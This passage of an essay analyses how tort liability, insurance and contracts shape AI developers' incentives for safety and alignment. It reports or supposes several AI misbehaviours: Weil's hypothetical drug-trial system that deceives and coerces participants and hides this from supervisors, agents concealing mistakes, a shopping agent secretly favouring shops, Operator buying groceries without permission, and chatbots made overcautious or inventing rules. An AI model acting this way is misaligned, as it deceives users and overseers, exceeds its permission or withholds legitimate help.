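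As the user does less, the developer is more likely to be the least-cost avoider. Someone who writes a letter themselves can catch a mistake with almost no extra effort, but someone who has an agent answer a month's letters can catch one only by reading them all. Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, writes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that checking every output by hand could in theory prevent the damage but would remove much of the reason to use an agent.

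The developer can fix a fault once for everybody. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers are often the least-cost avoiders because they control the design, the training data and the safety measures. Users typically lack the expertise and have little control.

The argument is even stronger when the victim is a third party. A patient who doesn't know that an AI system read her scan can't take precautions against its errors, so leaving her with the loss doesn't prevent harm. Herbosch would let her claim against both the developer and the doctor who chose to use the system.

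But a user who does very little may still know a lot. A doctor might spend ten seconds on each scan yet know the tool's error rate and which patients need a second test. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch argues that users should bear more responsibility as they become better able to make an informed choice. He favours strict liability for the developers of highly complex systems such as self-driving cars, whose risks a user can't be expected to understand. He would judge users more flexibly, based on the circumstances and what the developer had told them.

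Users also know and decide some things that developers can't. They know whether a folder holds the only copy of their wedding photographs, and can back it up for a few dollars. They decide whether a job is suitable for an agent. If the threat of liability is enough to deter a user who sets out to hurt someone, deterring that user is also the easiest way to prevent the harm.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, divides responsibility in a similar way. She says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

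### When nobody is driving

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell examined what happens when users have no control. Passengers in a driverless car can't drive carelessly, so making careless drivers pay can't prevent accidents. In Shavell's model, making manufacturers strictly liable, as many scholars therefore recommend, would leave the number of accidents unchanged.

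Two similar cars collide, and their owners, A and B, each lose $25,000. With no liability, each bears their own loss, so each will pay extra for a car that is less likely to crash. Under strict liability, A's manufacturer pays B $25,000 and recovers the money by charging A a fee for every mile, while B's manufacturer pays for A's loss. Either way, A considers only $25,000 of the accident's $50,000 cost. A safety feature that costs $1,000 and prevents $1,250 of expected harm would save A only $625, so A won't buy it.

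Shavell would make manufacturers pay damages to the state instead of to the victims, who would rely on their own insurance. A would then bear one $25,000 loss directly and pay for the other through the mileage fee.

His result depends on the victims also being customers, and on buyers understanding how safe each car is. Without liability, car buyers have no financial reason to pay for a pedestrian's safety. The stranger on the Melbourne gym's waiting list was in the same position as the pedestrian. Making developers liable for harm to such people would give them an incentive that the market doesn't supply. Shavell's objection is more relevant when customers' agents deal with one another, for example when two companies' purchasing agents botch a contract and both companies lose money.

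Shavell also gives a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence that applies well to AI. To decide whether a manufacturer was careless, a court needs to know which precautions were possible, and he doubts that judges could say whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. A strictly liable manufacturer has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those no judge will hear about. Judges would find it at least as hard to say how a developer should have chosen its training examples.

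### A stylised developer

A simple model shows how much the developer's share of a loss can matter. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real company.

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars on safety before releasing an agent, and the chance that the agent causes a $100 million loss is 0.1·e^(−0.5x). This chance is 10% if the developer spends nothing, and it falls by about 39% with each extra million. The developer expects to bear a share s of any loss. That share may be less than 1 because a jury blames the user, victims can't prove their case, or a contract shifts the loss to someone else.

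The developer chooses x to minimise its spending plus the damages it expects to pay:

x + s × 100 × 0.1·e^(−0.5x) = x + 10s·e^(−0.5x)

It keeps spending until another dollar on safety saves exactly a dollar in expected damages. This happens when 5s·e^(−0.5x) = 1, which gives

x = 2·ln(5s)

If s is 0.2 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the developer spends nothing.

| Developer's share of the loss | Spending on safety | Chance of harm | Spending plus expected loss |
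|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $3.2 million | 2% | $5.2 million |
| One third | $1.0 million | 6% | $7.0 million |
| One fifth | Nothing | 10% | $10.0 million |

When the developer's share of the loss falls from all of it to a third, the chance of harm triples. Under the model's assumptions, users can do nothing to prevent the accident, so they can't offset this increase. If users could easily prevent some accidents, it would make sense for them to bear part of the loss.

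A negligence rule can work better than these figures suggest. Suppose courts require $3.2 million of safety spending and excuse any developer that meets this standard. A developer that would bear half the loss if found careless can comply for $3.2 million, or it can spend $1.8 million, its best choice under strict liability, and expect to pay another $2 million in damages. Complying is cheaper, so the chance of harm falls to 2% instead of 4%. In this model, any developer that would bear more than about 37% of the loss meets the standard. A developer that expects to bear only a third would still be slightly better off being careless.

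This works only if courts choose the right standard. If they accepted spending $1 million as reasonable care, no developer would have a reason to spend more. And a careful developer's agent still has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million loss, which the victims would bear.

That leftover loss also affects which agents developers release. A careful developer whose agent would earn $4 million before safety costs makes about $0.8 million under the negligence rule and releases the agent, although its expected harm is $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for that harm, so it would expect to lose $1.2 million and would keep the agent off the market. Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, credits Shavell with showing in 1980 that only strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people choose to do.

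American developers will probably face negligence claims in most cases. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

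*Position*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, proposes giving courts more guidance by using existing research on machine learning and human–computer interaction to identify foreseeable harms and reasonable precautions.

Gabriel Weil raises a more basic objection to negligence in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices, so a developer gains little in court from inventing a better one. This matters for alignment because the established practices are not enough to make very capable systems reliably safe. Strict liability would reward a developer for any method that reduced harm, however new. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers truly strict liability a viable option when AI systems physically injure users or bystanders.

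### Which alignment work liability rewards

A developer that responds to liability is trying to reduce what it pays, and alignment is only one way to do that. Liability encourages alignment most reliably when someone can trace the harm to the agent, a court can put a price on it, and the developer can pay.

A purchase of eggs comes close to meeting all three conditions. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on groceries for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post reporter, without his permission. OpenAI had built in safeguards meant to prevent this. Fowler noticed the purchase, the receipt showed the price, and OpenAI could easily have repaid him. If the same thing happened to thousands of customers, the cost would give a developer an obvious reason to train its agents to ask first.

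Suppose a shopping agent secretly favors certain shops, which costs each of its 10 million users $6 a year. The total loss is $60 million a year, but hardly anyone would notice losing $6 or sue over it individually. A class action might recover some of the money if someone discovered the pattern. Until then, the developer's expected share of the loss could be close to zero.

Suing is even harder when an agent hides its mistakes. If a developer trains its agents to draw fewer complaints, it may get agents that do less damage or agents that are better at concealing it. Either result reduces the developer's legal bills, at least for a while, but only the agents that do less damage are better aligned.

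Haykel would make it easier to prove a case. If a claimant showed that an injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer showed otherwise. Yao, who would normally examine the log of an agent's steps, accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when that evidence is unavailable. Either rule would increase the developer's expected share, but neither would help a victim who never found out about the harm.

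Courts have no practical way to make developers pay for some harms. Weil mentions political disinformation and a chain of events in which one company publishes a model, rivals learn from it, and another laboratory rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead. No court would make the first company pay for an accident caused by that system. Liability also gives developers little reason to share alignment research, since they earn nothing when it prevents a competitor's accident. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government investment for such research.

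### Losses that no company could pay

A developer with $20 million in assets can't pay a $100 million judgment. In the stylised model, it would behave just like a developer that bears a fifth of the loss, and spend nothing on safety. An ordinary accident can cause more damage than a small company can pay for, and a catastrophe could exceed the means of even the largest. Weil argues in Noema that once damages exceed what a company and its insurance can pay, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

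He would therefore make developers pay punitive damages for near misses, on top of ordinary compensation. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives an additional $20 million.

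Weil's award would be hard to win under American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The award is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil believes state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but he accepts that the barriers are formidable.

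Another difficulty is that nobody can reliably estimate the 0.2%. The award would be $200 million at 0.02% and $20 billion at 2%, and opposing experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. A jury would at least know how the system had failed.

The calculation also assumes that the near miss was certain to happen and reach a court. If only one dangerous system in ten caused a near miss that reached a court, the award would have to be $20 billion to give developers the same incentive. The company might be unable to pay that much.

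A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledged this problem in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would give heavy weight to how closely the harm in court was connected to the larger risk, so that developers would gain most by preventing failures that could have become catastrophes. This is sensible, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate.

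Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against catastrophic losses, because managers tend to ignore them. He suggests that collective insurance, like the American nuclear industry's, may eventually help. Weil rejects the nuclear scheme as a model because it limits what companies owe. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would ensure the safety of a highly capable AI system, so developers should bear the whole risk.

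### What insurers can add

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer would then pay for the risk from the day it released a model. If no insurer would cover it and it could not raise enough money from investors to cover itself, it could not release the model. The framework Weil was due to present at Harvard College in February combines this insurance requirement with strict liability and punitive damages (Harvard College, 2026).

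Insurance helps only if the premium depends on what the developer does. If the developer in the stylised model paid the same premium however much it spent on safety, and the policy covered every loss, it would save money by spending nothing on safety. To prevent this, its insurer would have to understand alignment well enough to charge a careless developer more.

Many insurers currently seem more interested in avoiding the risk than in pricing it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from American businesses' liability policies. The broadest covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another covers only that last category, and the third covers injuries and damage caused by a business's products or completed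 work. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses, though not every policy will necessarily contain them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs.

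A restaurant whose insurance policy excludes harm caused by AI has more reason to choose a reliable booking agent, but only if the owner has read the policy. Otherwise, the exclusion prevents no harm and may leave an injured customer with nobody who can pay.

A San Francisco startup called Harbor wants to sell the missing insurance. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it has raised $10 million and plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. This would give Harbor a direct financial interest in preventing harm by the agents it monitors.

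### Contracts and safe harbours

A developer can also reduce its share of a loss by getting somebody else to agree to pay it. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the model. It wants legislatures to make such terms void for the most powerful models.

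These contracts are less harmful if the deployer knows what it is buying. A bank that agrees to pay for an agent's mistakes can demand a lower price or choose a safer supplier, so the developer still has a reason to make the agent safe. A hairdresser who clicks "accept" can't judge the model or negotiate. The contract then moves the cost away from the only party that could have prevented the harm.

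Ball thinks better contracts could replace much of tort law. AI systems acting for each side could quickly negotiate terms that suit the risk, so a developer might promise to cover far more of a florist's losses than a hospital's. Developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information about their models.

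A commenter on Ball's essay replied that the hardest cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for third parties, but an injured bystander has no say in their terms. If developers were shielded from tort claims, bystanders would also lose the threat of a lawsuit, which is what gives the companies signing the contract a reason to provide for them.

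Ball also discusses a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they met agreed best practices. They would know in advance what the law expected of them, and a startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. Haykel objects to schemes like this because private certifiers may compete for customers by being lenient, audits can go out of date within months, and careless developers can stay out. Haykel's strongest objection is that Operator bought the eggs despite safeguards designed by one of the most capable companies in the field. Until developers know which practices work, a safe harbour may protect them for following ineffective ones.

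### Approval clicks

An approval request can prevent an accident, but it can also create evidence against the user. A developer whose agent asks "Proceed?" before each of 200 steps can later show a jury that the user agreed to the disastrous one, even if the user had no practical way to assess it. Approval requests can therefore create a legal version of the moral crumple zone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while whoever designed the faulty memory or search component is not.

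American fault rules can make such a click very valuable to a developer. Haykel counts 33 states where injured people recover nothing once their own share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, any fault at all can defeat the claim. Only 12 states reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault, however large that share is.

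Suppose an agent wipes its user's business records, and a jury would put 40% of the fault on the user if there were no approval step and 60% if there were one. In states that only reduce damages in proportion to the user's fault, adding the approval step cuts the developer's share of the loss from 60% to 40%. In the 33 states that bar recovery once the user's fault crosses a threshold, it cuts that share from 60% to zero. If the developer in the stylised model faced only claims like this one, its safety spending would fall from $2.2 million to $1.4 million in the proportional states and to zero in the threshold states.

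Real approval steps prevent some harm, so courts shouldn't ignore them. The weight courts give an approval should depend on whether the user had time to understand the request, as when an automated car asks its driver to take over. If a developer knows that users approve 99% of requests within a second, it has good evidence that many users aren't reading the requests.

### Less useful agents

The easiest way to prevent an agent from causing harm is often to make it do less. A developer that has to pay damages for bad medical answers but earns nothing extra from good ones may train its chatbot to send everyone to a doctor. People who can't afford a doctor would be worse off, but they couldn't sue over advice they never received.

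Herbosch worries that a developer may invest too little if it bears all of the harm from its AI but receives only part of the benefit. Some of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying for the AI. Self-driving cars may make roads safer for cyclists, for example, and a system's mistakes today may help its developer build a safer one for future users. But reducing the developer's liability would leave victims with more of the cost, and they often can't prevent the harm, so Herbosch suggests combining strict liability with public subsidies or compulsory insurance.

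Weil also prefers subsidies to reduced liability. If the government wants more AI drug research, it can fund that research without excusing a careless developer of shopping agents. Subsidies are the better approach in principle, though they depend on the government choosing the right projects.

### Models that anyone can download

After publishing an open-weight model, a developer can't repair every copy, monitor its use or charge users for the risk. Someone else may also remove the model's safeguards. The least-cost avoider could then be the business that built an agent on the model or the company that hosts it, and Axios notes that it is hard to decide which of them should pay.

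Only the developer can decide how to train the model and whether to publish it. Without liability, it would have less reason to make safeguards that are hard to remove, but if it were strictly liable for everything anyone later did with the model, it might never publish it, even if most people would use it safely. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a biological weapon. But liability can't address the way open models may speed up competition between laboratories, so he accepts that these models may need some direct regulation.

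### Whether liability has changed what developers do

There is little evidence about how liability affects what developers do about alignment. Haykel describes several cases in which companies quickly changed an AI system, but none of the companies was responding to a court judgment. In 2021, Amazon's assistant Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Amazon blocked similar answers after news reports. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1, and the dealer disabled the chatbot once the story spread. In April 2025, a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule that customers could use only one device. Many customers cancelled their subscriptions, and the company apologised, paid refunds and promised to label AI replies.

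Bad publicity and lost customers are enough to explain all three changes. These pressures worked quickly because the mistakes were easy to understand and, in Cursor's case, because the victims were paying customers. A stranger harmed by someone else's agent has much less influence over the agent's developer.

Developers have also made changes after people sued them. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the Raine family's lawsuit in 2025. In November that year, about a year after Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The timing suggests the lawsuits mattered, but both companies were also facing regulators and heavy press coverage. Age checks and parental controls can protect children without making the underlying model better aligned.

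Liability may have had an effect despite the lack of judgments. Weil argues that companies respond to the damages they expect to pay, so a developer might fix a problem years before any court considers it. Outsiders could rarely tell whether the company made the change because of liability or wanted to make it anyway.

Europe may soon provide a better test, because its new product liability directive is about to apply. If developers then give European users more cautious agents than they give American users, publicity probably won't be the reason, because it reaches both places. Researchers would still have to separate the directive's effect from the effects of the EU's other AI rules.
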